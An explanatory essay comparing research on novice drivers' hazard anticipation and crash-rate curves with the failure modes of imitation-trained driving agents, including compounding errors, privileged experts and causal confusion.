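# What human hazard perception training suggests about generalization in imitation-trained agents

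## Hazard anticipation, imitation learning and why the two are compared

Hazard anticipation is the skill of foreseeing where a danger could arise on the road and acting before it does. Courses and licence tests usually call it hazard perception, and NHTSA, the US road safety agency, notes that new drivers do worse on such tests than experienced ones. Imitation learning trains an agent, such as the software that drives a car, to copy what an expert did in recorded situations. These agents tend to do well in situations that resemble the recordings but badly in situations that their own actions bring about. Psychologists have worked for over twenty years on teaching new drivers to allow for dangers they cannot see yet. People who build driving agents want their agents to do this too, so it is natural to ask whether the same teaching methods would work for them.

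### A truck beside a crosswalk

Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003), in *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age*, recorded where 72 people looked as they drove through 16 risky scenes in a simulator. In one scene, a truck stands on the right side of a straight two-lane suburban road, immediately before a marked crosswalk. A driver coming up behind it cannot see whether anyone is crossing in front of the truck, and a car is approaching in the opposite lane. According to the paper, a safe driver treats the hidden stretch of road as a possible source of danger and checks the truck's front edge for pedestrians while passing. Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher, in *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior*, add that the driver should steer further to the left.

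Among 16- and 17-year-olds in their first six months of driving, 9.5% looked past the edge of the truck, compared with 28.6% of drivers aged 19 to 29 and 57.1% of drivers aged 60 to 75. With 24 people in each group, only the difference between the youngest and oldest was statistically significant in this scene, but the groups ranked in the same order in 12 of the 14 scenes with usable data. The oldest drivers may be compensating for poorer sight and slower reactions, so 57% is not necessarily the right target for a 25-year-old. Even untrained novices looked more often when there was a reason to. In the comparison of trained and untrained novices, the untrained ones glanced right in 37.1% of the risky scenes that called for it and in 18.2% of the stretches of road where nothing did.

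The researchers made sure that no pedestrian stepped out in these drives because they feared that drivers who met one would start watching for pedestrians everywhere. On ordinary roads, too, there is usually nobody behind the truck, so a driver who passes it without considering that someone might be there gets no sign of having made a mistake.

Suppose an engineer records experienced drivers on this road and trains an agent on the recordings. Some of those drivers will have eased off the accelerator and moved left, and from enough examples the agent could learn to do the same when a truck is stopped before a crosswalk. But *Learning by Watching* (2021), a method for training driving agents, defines the action at each moment as steering, throttle and brake, a common choice that leaves out where the driver looked. Psychologists use the driver's glance to judge whether the driver has understood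 the scene, but it leaves no trace in the actions the agent copies unless the driver also slowed or moved over. And if only three in ten drivers in their twenties look, many recordings of "experienced" driving presumably contain no anticipation to copy.

Demonstrations can convey this kind of caution when they are collected for that purpose. In *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations*, Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) had 24 people drive past a simulated roadside hazard that blocked much of the view. The driving model they built from those drives also handled several such hazards in a row. This is encouraging, but all 24 people drove that scene, which would make up a tiny share of a general collection of recordings.

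### What anticipating involves

*Hazard anticipation of young novice drivers* (Vlakveld, 2011) gives the most complete definition of hazard anticipation, which *Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) reproduces in full. The driver first detects and recognises a situation that makes a crash more likely, for example when the road between a truck and a crosswalk is hidden from view. The driver then predicts how the situation could become an acute threat, such as a pedestrian walking out, and feels some risk. Finally, the driver acts to reduce that feeling by slowing or moving over, which leaves enough margin to avoid a crash if the pedestrian appears. The sequence can range from automatic to deliberate.

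The feeling of risk matters because a novice might think of the pedestrian, not worry, and keep going at the same speed. From outside, that drive looks like the drive of a novice who never thought of the pedestrian. Vlakveld's thesis investigated whether young drivers' difficulty comes from poor prediction or a greater willingness to accept risk, each of which would require different training.

A latent hazard is a danger that has not appeared but could. In a comparison of two desktop hazard tests, Vlakveld called a latent hazard covert when the other road user is out of sight, like the pedestrian behind the truck, and overt when the road user is visible but might start to behave dangerously, like a child standing on the kerb with a ball. The truck scene contains a latent hazard even when the crosswalk is empty, because the driver cannot know that it is empty.

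Training is of little use if it works only on the scenes in the course. *Do crashes and near crashes in simulator-based training enhance novice drivers' visual ...* (Vlakveld, Romoser and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes near transfer, where the learner meets a similar hazard in a different environment, from far transfer, where the latent hazard is of another kind. ("Learner" here means a person or an agent in training; a "learner driver" is someone who may drive only under supervision.) Two scenes from Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), a short computer course for new drivers, illustrate the difference for someone who has practised only on the truck scene. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-lane road on which cars in the left lane hide a crosswalk. The road is wider and there is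 no truck, but the danger is still a pedestrian coming out from behind a vehicle, so success there would be near transfer. It also describes a left turn close to the crest of a hill that hides oncoming traffic. This scene shares no visible features with the truck scene, only the idea that something may be moving where the driver cannot see, so success there would be far transfer.

The boundary between near and far transfer is a matter of judgement, so researchers can make far transfer look better by choosing test scenes that are fairly similar to the training scenes. In the Vlakveld experiment, training improved where novices looked in both near and far transfer tests, but the effect was smaller in far transfer. Researchers record where people look as a surrogate measure for crashes, which are much too rare to count in an experiment with 36 drivers.

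### Copying an expert

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. The expert is the person or program whose actions the agent is trained to copy. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats copying as ordinary supervised learning: the network receives what the expert observed and learns to predict what the expert did. With $N$ recorded moments, each consisting of an observation $o_i$ and the expert's action $a_i^*$, training looks for

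$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i^*\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ is the set of the network's adjustable numbers, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the policy's action departs from the expert's. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average penalty over all the recorded moments.

This formula does not account for collisions. It also gives every moment the same weight, so if one moment in 10,000 shows a truck before a crosswalk, a policy can handle that scene badly and still have a very low average loss. The choice of $\ell$ matters as well. Suppose three in ten recorded drivers slow by 10 km/h at the truck, the other seven do not slow, and the camera images are alike. If $\ell$ is the squared error, the loss is lowest when the policy slows by 3 km/h, which none of the drivers did. *Safe Imitation Learning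 on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a mild version of this, in which a policy reproduced the main pattern of human driving but lost its quicker adjustments. A policy that assigns probabilities to several actions and picks one avoids the averaging, but if it copies these drivers faithfully, it will pass the truck without slowing seven times in ten.

The choice of expert also matters. In *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs* (2024), the expert is a program that reads the position, heading and speed of every road user directly from the simulator, while the policy gets only sensor data. Such an expert is called privileged because it has information that the policy will not have. At the truck, a privileged expert knows whether there is a pedestrian, so it can brake early when there is one and drive on when there isn't. The policy's camera shows the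 same picture in both cases, so the policy receives contradictory examples that it cannot tell apart.

*LEAD* (2025) addressed this by hiding from the expert any moving road user outside the policy's camera view, and by making the expert drive more cautiously, for example at night and in heavy rain. A policy trained on the altered expert scored 11 points higher on one simulated driving benchmark (Longest6 v2) and 1.37 points higher on another (Bench2Drive), although the expert drove no better. Removing the contradiction alone doesn't produce hazard anticipation. An expert that cannot see the pedestrian and has no rule about hidden crosswalks will consistently drive past. To demonstrate anticipation, it must also slow down when the hidden crosswalk is empty. Human experts raise a similar problem. *IGDrivSim* (2024) found that people, who perceive more of the road than the agents copying them,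 respond earlier to nearby vehicles and to the edges of the road. The resulting shortfall is called the imitation gap.

An open-loop test compares the finished policy's predictions with a fixed recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, as they do on a road. The results can differ drastically. In the 2021 highway study, the behaviourally cloned baseline drifted out of its lane after a few seconds in closed loop.

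Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use, including those its own errors create. A policy that passes the truck half a metre closer than any recorded driver gets a view that no recording contains, which makes another error more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length of the drive.

Causal confusion is reliance on a cue that correlates with the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. If the recorded drivers usually reached the truck behind another car that was also slowing, the policy may have learned to respond to brake lights, in which case it will not slow when it reaches the truck alone. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* points out that giving a policy more information can therefore make it perform worse.

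### How far the comparison goes

People do not learn to drive mainly by copying. Learners drive from early on and are told about their mistakes, but nobody gives them the correct action for every moment. Much of the learning also happens after the test. New drivers interviewed for *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* felt that even their steering and gear changes improved substantially in that period. *Learning to Drive Safely* argues that some things have to be learned then: no responsible supervisor would let a learner's attention wander, so novices must learn to keep it on the road when they are alone. The closest machine learning method is probably DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the policy acts, an expert labels the situations it gets into, and training resumes with those added. Unlike a learner driver, though, the policy still gets the correct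 actions from an expert.

According to *Self-explaining roads*, experienced drivers have learned the regularities of different kinds of road and look at inconspicuous places that matter, while novices tend to scan every kind of road in the same way. A network might learn these regularities too. But the feeling of risk in Vlakveld's definition has no counterpart in the behavioural cloning objective, so a course that works on people by frightening them a little might not work on a policy.

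The comparison is also pieced together from two literatures that developed separately. Studies of human drivers mostly measure gaze and crashes, while studies of imitation-trained agents mostly measure planned paths and benchmark scores. No published study appears to have given people and an imitation-trained policy the same hazard training and then tested both for near and far transfer. Some studies of machines alone do use scenes or questions that a driving psychologist would recognise.

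Some of the research concerns vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, and in driving versions may also produce a planned path. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, asking, among other things, whether the risk in each was immediate or latent. The models were right between 1.6% and 12.4% of the time, while answering "latent" every time would have been right 80.8% of the time. The study had no human comparison group, undergraduates supplied the labels, and much larger models exist, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that general-purpose models predict where people look for an object even when the object is absent from the picture, which is close to what a driver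 needs to do in the truck example. The models had no training on gaze data, but nobody has yet checked the finding on moving traffic.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It added a parked vehicle and an emerging pedestrian to reconstructions of real streets, and paired each scene with a version without the pedestrian. The expert slowed before the parked vehicle in both versions, so the policies had consistent examples of anticipation to copy. In open-loop tests on unseen streets, the share of scenes in which one model, ReCogDrive, avoided any predicted collision rose from 39.0% to 76.5% after five rounds of training. On a real car, it got past safely in four runs out of five, up from one. The model had learned to slow in advance, but its braking once the pedestrian was in view remained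 weak.

When the researchers left the twins out of training, the model learned to brake indiscriminately, which raised the collision-free share to 94.4%. Pradhan and colleagues guarded against the same mistake in people by counting glances on stretches of road with no hazard, to make sure that trained novices were not simply looking around more. The two fields arrived at the same control, apparently independently. But the pedestrian tests involved the same kind of hazard as the training, so they test near transfer at most, and no human drivers took them.

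## How quickly new drivers become safer

Learner drivers rarely crash while supervised, but their crash rate jumps when they start to drive alone. The rate then falls for some years, most steeply over the first six months or 1,000 miles according to *Learning to Drive Safely*. Because this fall happens without any training, a course for new drivers has to reduce crashes by more than experience alone does. If an instructor trained people in the week they got their licences, their crashes would fall by about a quarter between the first and sixth months even if the training had done nothing.

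### The curve in two American states

That drop of a quarter comes from *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey* (Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2014), which matched licence records with police crash reports for 410,230 people who first got a licence to drive alone between the ages of 17 and 20. There were 229 crashes per 10,000 drivers in the first month and 169 in the sixth. The rate then fell by 16 or 17% every six months, to 140 in the twelfth month, 116 in the eighteenth and 98 in the twenty-fourth.

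Age at licensing makes a difference at the start and very little by the sixth month. The table gives crashes per 10,000 drivers.

| Month after licensing | Just turned 17 | 17½ to 18 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 195 | 204 | 183 | 169 |
| 3 | 209 | 185 | 190 | 192 | 168 |
| 6 | 170 | 174 | 165 | 170 | 161 |
| 12 | 139 | 146 | 137 | 138 | 109 |
| 24 | 86 | 107 | 115 | 116 | 102 |

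Almost half of the drivers started within a month of their 17th birthday, the earliest that New Jersey allows, and they account for most of the steep early fall. The rate among people who started at 20 fell by only 5% in the first six months. The last figure in the youngest group's column, 86, may be too low because Curry and colleagues could not reliably tell who had moved out of the state. Someone who leaves for college at 18 still counts as a driver but no longer appears in New Jersey's crash reports.

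These figures also give an upper limit on what training could achieve. The youngest starters had about 12 crashes per 100 drivers in their first six months. At the rate they reached two years after licensing, they would have had about 5. A course that made them that safe from the first day would therefore prevent about 7 crashes per 100 drivers in those six months. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a randomised trial in Pennsylvania that follows its drivers for the same six months.

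North Carolina's curve looks similar. Foss, Martell and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics*, analysed 256,975 crashes in the first three years after drivers got their licences at 16 or 17. The rate was 228 per 10,000 drivers in the first month, nearly identical to New Jersey's, and 97 in the thirty-sixth. They fitted the formula

$$y = a\,x^{b}, \qquad b = -0.273$$

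where $y$ is the crash rate in month $x$ and $a$ sets the height of the curve. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the rate by $2^{-0.273} \approx 0.83$, so the rate is about 17% lower in month 4 than in month 2, and 17% lower again in month 8. Errors fall along a curve of this shape when people practise all kinds of tasks, which is one reason to think that new drivers are learning something. The match with New Jersey is only partial, though: the rate there also fell by 17% between months 6 and 12, but then by 30% between months 12 and 24.

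What they are learning is less clear. Crashes during left turns, which in the United States cross the oncoming traffic, fell by 78% over the three years, and crashes while pulling out of a driveway or car park fell by 70%. Crashes in which the car overturned or ran off the road to the right also fell quickly. But crashes while slowing or stopping fell by only 35%, and rear-end collisions generally declined slowly. Foss and colleagues concluded that the types that fell quickly came from a lack of understanding, and that following too closely is more of a habit. They were surprised that these drivers still had so much to learn after holding a learner's licence for at least 12 months.

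A left turn requires a guess about what oncoming drivers will do, so better hazard anticipation could explain some of that improvement. Running off the road seems more likely to come from poor control or driving too fast. Police reports can't settle this because they don't record what the driver expected.

### The same teenagers before and after licensing

State records cover few supervised miles, so they are a poor guide to the jump at licensing. For Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues, in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk* (2020), researchers put cameras, GPS and accelerometers in the cars of 90 teenagers in southwestern Virginia within three weeks of their getting a learner's permit. They followed 82 of them into their first year of driving alone. The teenagers drove 1,259 miles on average under supervision, spread over 89 days, and had 9 crashes between them. In the first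 independent year they averaged 4,638 miles and had 49 crashes that damaged property or were serious enough to report to the police. In crashes per 1,000 miles, that is

$$\text{supervised: } \frac{9}{90 \times 1.259} \approx 0.08 \qquad\qquad \text{alone: } \frac{49}{82 \times 4.638} \approx 0.13$$

On these figures the crash rate rises by about 60% when the supervisor leaves, but the 49 independent crashes exclude minor contacts, such as a tyre striking a kerb, and the 9 supervised crashes may include them. *First Year of Driving* (Gershon, Sita and colleagues, 2018) reports 71 crashes in the same teenagers' independent driving, presumably including minor ones. That gives 0.19 per 1,000 miles, more than double the supervised rate. With only nine supervised crashes, the true supervised rate could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.15, a range that includes 0.13 but not 0.19. The trips also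 differed, but a wholesale move to faster roads does not explain the increase, because average speed hardly changed (26 mph supervised and 27 mph alone).

Eleven of the 82 teenagers together had 32 of the 49 crashes, and 54 had none. Ehsani and colleagues looked for features of the learner period that were associated with later crashes. They expressed each association as a hazard ratio, which compares the crash rates of drivers who differ on that feature by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the group. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes.

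Coders counted mistakes in a 30-second clip from every five minutes of each teenager's first and last ten hours of practice. Teenagers who made more performance errors in the first ten hours, such as losing control of the car, later had a first crash at less than half the rate of those who made fewer (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.86). This ratio is adjusted for personality and abrupt driving. Without the adjustment, it is 0.62 for a first crash, with an interval that just includes 1, and 0.55 for all crashes in the year, with an interval clearly below 1.

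Abrupt manoeuvres such as hard braking and sharp cornering were associated with a higher risk of crashing (hazard ratio 1.27), as was thrill-seeking (1.67). Drivers who practised on a larger share of the available days had fewer crashes over the whole year (0.61).

The researchers suggest that teenagers can learn from mistakes they make while driving with a parent, and that abrupt manoeuvres may reflect an aggressive style that the teenager keeps. This is plausible, but the researchers did not control how many mistakes the teenagers made. Some parents may have taken their children onto difficult roads sooner, which would lead to more early mistakes and better driving later, even if the teenagers learned nothing from the mistakes.

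### A year with no improvement

Data from the same cars seem to contradict the curve. A 2018 study led by Pnina Gershon, summarised by the US government's child health research institute (NICHD) in *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license*, combined crashes with near-crashes, in which someone needed a last-moment manoeuvre to avoid a crash. The combined rate was eight times higher in the teenagers' first three months of driving alone than in their last three months under supervision. It did not fall over the first year of independent driving, and risky driving such as sudden braking fell only modestly. Rapaport reported in a news story on the findings that, over that year, the teenagers were more than six times as likely as the adults in the study to have a crash or near-crash. The researchers said that the teenagers' risk should have gone down if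 they had been learning from experience.

The difference in units does not explain why the New Jersey and Virginia results conflict. New Jersey's rates are per driver, and new drivers tend to drive more over time. Foss and colleagues cite survey data showing that American 17-year-olds drove 37% more than 16-year-olds. If crashes per driver fall while mileage rises, crashes per mile must fall even faster, which makes Virginia's flat per-mile rate more surprising.

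What the researchers counted matters more. Of the 203 events in the independent year, 132 were near-crashes. If a novice who would have hit the car in front in September has learned by March to brake just in time, the driver is safer, but the combined count of crashes and near-crashes is the same. This is a guess about what happened in Virginia, but it would make crashes fall while the combined count stayed flat for the same drivers.

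The study was also small. If its 203 events had followed the curve of New Jersey's youngest starters, with equal mileage in each quarter, about 66 would have come in the first quarter and 40 in the last. A gap that size would usually show up if the events were independent, but a few drivers had most of the crashes, so one or two teenagers having more crashes in the last quarter could hide it. The average for a small group also depends heavily on the mix of drivers in it. *Learning to Drive Safely* describes an earlier study that recorded 42 novices for 18 months. About a third had few or no crashes and near-crashes throughout, another third had many and did not improve, and the rest had many for about six months and then became nearly as safe as the safest third.

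The falling curve is the more reliable result because it is based on actual crashes among hundreds of thousands of drivers. The flat curve is mainly a reason to be cautious about using near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes. Near-crashes may help identify risky drivers but be a poor measure of whether a driver has improved since last month, which is what a training study usually has to measure. Developers who track an agent's emergency braking could face the same problem.

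### Whether more practice helps

If experience makes drivers safer, more supervised practice should make some of that improvement happen sooner. *Learning to Drive Safely* (2016) found no convincing evidence that it does. *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (National Academies, 2025), by researchers at Virginia Tech, reported the first statistically significant evidence from recorded driving. The study divided teenagers into a half that had practised more, averaging 52.7 hours, and a half that had practised less, averaging 17 hours (Virginia requires 45). According to Virginia Tech's summary, *New study*, the half with more practice had 12 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 hours of driving, about 30% fewer than the other half's 17.

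This is a new analysis of the same 82 teenagers, not a replication. The difference was mainly among the girls. Boys with more practice had a higher rate than other boys while supervised and in their first six months of driving alone. The statistical model also left out differences between individual drivers, which makes a result look more certain than it is when a few drivers cause a large share of the events. Ehsani and colleagues allowed for such differences in their analysis of repeated crashes. They estimated an 18% lower crash rate for each additional 1,200 miles of practice, with an interval from 37% lower to 8% higher. That estimate is in the same direction but is compatible with no effect.

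Families who practise more probably differ in other ways too. In the first six months after licensing, adults rode along on roughly 10% of the well-practised teenagers' trips, against 5% for the others. Gershon and colleagues found that the crash and near-crash rate was 72% lower with an adult passenger than with no passenger. An extra 5% of trips at that lower rate would lower the overall rate by only about 4%, so the adults' presence explains little of the 30% difference directly, but it does suggest that these teenagers' parents were more involved. The well-practised teenagers also drove more once they were alone, and people who drive more tend to have fewer crashes per mile.

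Outside Virginia the evidence is mixed. Ehsani and colleagues cite a study of 2,457 Swedish teenagers in which those who had practised for about 120 hours crashed 46% less often than those who had practised for about 50. A study of 911 American teenagers found no link between crashes and either miles or months of practice. Both studies relied on the drivers' own reports.

Supervised practice may do little because so much of it is easy. In the Virginia recordings, between 86 and 90% of supervised trips were on familiar routes, and only about 10% of the hours were at night. *Steering teens safe* cites research in which parents mostly supervised in daylight, on residential roads and in light traffic, and did not move on to harder conditions over time. Fifty hours of such practice could leave a learner with very little experience of latent hazards. Adding thousands of hours of routine driving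 to an agent's training set could similarly add very few examples of them.

### What changes when the supervisor gets out

The jump in crash risk at licensing is too sudden to come from a change in the teenager's skill or maturity. After passing the test, the teenager no longer has a supervisor in the passenger seat and can choose when and where to drive.

Supervisors handle much of the driving task for learners by giving directions, telling them when to slow down, and pointing out dangers. *Learning to Drive Safely* gives the example "a pedestrian might emerge from that hidden crosswalk", which is the thought most novices fail to have at the parked truck. A learner who slows down after that remark passes the truck safely without having anticipated the danger, so the parent is partly responsible for the learner's clean record. Parents seldom turn such warnings into a general rule, and *HazAPP*,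 the protocol for a trial of better parental teaching, cites recordings in which they talked mostly about handling the car and finding the way. Some of the new drivers interviewed for *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* found that making decisions alone felt like a different task, even though they had made the same decisions beside an instructor.

The lower rate with adult passengers fits this account, but the rate was also 36% lower with teenage passengers, who presumably give less help, so accompanied trips may be safer for other reasons. Testing a driving agent with a human ready to take over still raises the same problem. If the human intervenes early, a low crash count is little evidence of the agent's skill, and a record of what the agent was about to do at each intervention is more useful.

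Changes in exposure affect crash rates mainly when drivers gain new freedoms. New Jersey restricts night driving and passengers for at least the first year, after which drivers can visit an office for a full licence. Drivers who did so in the thirteenth month had a crash rate 24% higher that month than those who had not, and the difference was 81% for those who waited until the eighteenth month. Curry and colleagues checked whether the drivers who switched had been riskier all along, and found that their crash rate rose only in the month of the switch. They may have gone to the office because they were about to drive more. However, exposure cannot explain the long fall in crashes. In North Carolina, crashes in which the novice was hit while stopped, which are mostly the other driver's fault, rose slightly for the first nine or ten months. That suggests the novices were driving more while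 their total crashes were falling.

Maturity is too slow to explain a drop of a third in six months, but it could explain why the youngest starters begin so badly. Among New Jersey drivers who had just turned 18, those with a year's experience had 141 crashes per 10,000 and those in their first month had 212. These drivers were the same age, so the difference suggests that experience matters, though people who get a licence late may differ in other ways, such as income. Ohio's figures are hard to explain by maturity. According to *Licensing examination and crash outcomes postlicensure in young drivers*, people licensed there at 16 had a crash rate 27% lower in the first two months than people licensed at 18. Ohio's graduated licensing rules cover drivers under 18, whereas New Jersey's restrictions apply to new drivers up to 21, so the rules may matter more than two years of added maturity.

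That leaves experience as the main reason for the fall, but drivers learn several things at once from experience. The drivers interviewed in England said they could predict other drivers' actions better after two or three months. They also drove faster, followed more closely and accepted smaller gaps, so they were using some of their new skill to get there sooner. A small earlier study, cited in the same paper, tested hazard perception one, five and nine months after licensing and found no substantial change. In a test-track experiment, novices dialling a phone were no better at stopping for a red light after a year of driving than at the start, which suggests that attention improves slowly too.

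The protocol for *HazAPP* treats the fall in crashes as a sign that novices are learning to anticipate hazards. They probably are, but crashes could fall in the same way if novices were mostly learning to judge gaps and stay on the road. The protocol also cites research attributing just over 45% of novices' crashes to a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard. If that is about right, even a course that taught perfect hazard anticipation would fail to prevent roughly half of their crashes.

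## How agents trained by imitation fail

New drivers improve over months of dealing with the situations they get themselves into. A behaviourally cloned policy is trained only on demonstrations, so it first faces the consequences of its own mistakes after deployment, when errors can compound and causal confusion can start to do harm.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse a policy can do when it leaves the expert's path. Suppose a drive consists of $T$ decisions, and each moment carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In situations the expert encountered, the policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$.

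Until the policy makes an error, it is in a situation that the expert could have been in, so the chance that its first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. After that error the training data may offer no guidance, so assume the worst, which is that this moment and every later one cost 1. An error at step $t$ then costs at most $T-t+1$. Adding up all the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

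With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this is 5.05. But that sum assumes that errors are equally likely at every step. If 0.001 is only an average, the errors could all come at the start, where they do the most damage. A policy that errs with probability 0.1 on its first decision, and never again while on the expert's path, also has an average error rate of 0.001. It ruins all 100 steps in one drive out of ten, for an expected cost of 10. Nothing can be worse than that, so the general bound is

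$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert. If errors had no after-effects, the same policy would make 0.1 errors per drive, so compounding can make things up to 100 times worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that there are problems in which the cost really does grow this fast.

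For a car, the bound becomes uninformative within a minute. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small policy that makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound for one minute is 1,440, which is higher than the maximum possible loss of 1,200. So the theory neither predicts nor rules out that a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time will fail for almost the whole minute.

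How much a mistake matters depends largely on whether it can be undone. Ross and colleagues also considered how much a wrong action would add to the expert's cost from then on if the expert took over right after it. If it would add at most $u$, the policy's extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. DAgger is designed to make that error rate small. With $u = 3$ and the numbers above, the extra cost is at most 0.3.

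A car that is slightly off-centre can steer back within a second or two, so $u$ is small for most lane-keeping errors. It is also small at the parked truck when nobody is behind it. But if a pedestrian steps out, a car that arrived 10 km/h too fast may have no good action left. The pessimistic bound is therefore most relevant in situations such as latent hazards, even if a policy recovers from nearly all its other mistakes.

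### When the worst case applies

The quadratic bound assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as drives get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this assumption is often too pessimistic. If the same network makes the decision at every step, longer recordings also give it more examples to learn from. Suppose the recorded drives become ten times as long, so that $T = 1{,}000$, and the extra examples bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.0001. Then $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, ten times the earlier figure, whereas it would be 1,000 if $\varepsilon$ had stayed at 0.001.

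Their analysis uses the log loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. A low log loss over whole recorded drives limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a drive, a stronger guarantee than a low average error per step. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to $T$, and if the total cost of a drive has a fixed upper limit, the extra cost need not grow with $T$.

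This requires that the policy network can match the expert under some setting of its parameters, which it cannot do when the expert acts on information the network lacks.

Steering and braking raise a further difficulty because they are continuous. If the expert steers by 2.00 degrees and the policy by 2.01, the actions don't match, so counting mismatches would give an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for a policy that drives well. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) notes that the more optimistic guarantees rely on a kind of match that can't be achieved with continuous actions. It also proves that errors can compound much faster than quadratically. Even when disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable, in some problems the error of any smooth, deterministic policy is larger in use than on the expert's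 data by a factor that grows exponentially with $T$.

The proof can be illustrated with two cars that respond differently to the controls, each with its own expert. The recordings aren't enough to determine which car the policy will drive, and the corrections that steady one car destabilise the other. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both cars, but it wouldn't be imitation. Any policy that copies the expert closely will therefore make small errors grow in at least one of the cars. When the researchers simulated a system of this kind, ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss eventually did worse than random control inputs.

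Several methods can prevent this failure. A policy can commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), or it can generate each action by starting from random noise and refining it (a diffusion policy). In the simulation, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and combining them with chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's data cover enough of the area around the usual path. If the system is unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow by themselves, a more sophisticated policy is no longer enough, but data with this broader coverage can still work.

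These theorems show that hard cases exist, but most roads are probably not among them. Kieto's policy outputs continuous steering, throttle and brake, and it learned from only 3.3 hours of simulated driving. In the reported runs, it then drove for hours without a collision, including on routes outside its training data. The training drives started up to 25 cm off-centre and 3 degrees off-heading, which may have supplied some of the spread that the theory requires. But the car was alone on the road, and only 2% of the training examples involved any braking. The results are therefore decent evidence that cloned policies can keep a lane, but weak evidence about anything involving hazards.

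Compounding errors remain a practical problem where there is other traffic. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) deals with traffic simulators, which generate the movements of all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene. Developers typically train these simulators by behavioural cloning first, but the simulators accumulate errors once they run on their own output. Recent methods therefore add a second round of training on drives the simulator has generated.

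### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can fail even if it never drifts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other does not, because it brakes only in response to the light, which stays off until the car brakes.

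The extra information hurts because training favours whatever predicts the expert's action. The light is on in nearly every frame where the expert brakes, and it is much easier to recognise than a distant pedestrian. The recordings do not indicate that the light is an effect of braking. The correlation between the light and braking holds whenever the expert drives, and fails only when the policy's own actions start to control the light.

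Covering the dashboard wouldn't solve the general problem, because the light only records the driver's previous action, and a policy can get much the same information from its speed, earlier camera frames or its own past positions. The previous action predicts the next one extremely well. Suppose an hour of driving contains 72,000 decisions, each either to brake or not, and the driver brakes 30 times. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only when braking starts or ends, which is 60 times in the hour. Its error rate is 0.00083, lower than the 0.001 in the worked example above. But when the policy drives by itself, it starts with the brake off and keeps repeating that action, so it never brakes.

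The researchers tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In each game, one policy learned from the ordinary screen, and another learned from the same demonstrations with the previous action shown as a number in the corner of the screen. The table gives their scores and those of the remedy described below, which needed a compressed version of each screen.

| What the policy saw | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
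|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Screen with previous action | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary screen, compressed | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Screen with previous action, compressed | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| The same, after targeted interventions | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

In Pong, a policy given the previous action as input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than one without it, but it lost on average while the other won comfortably.

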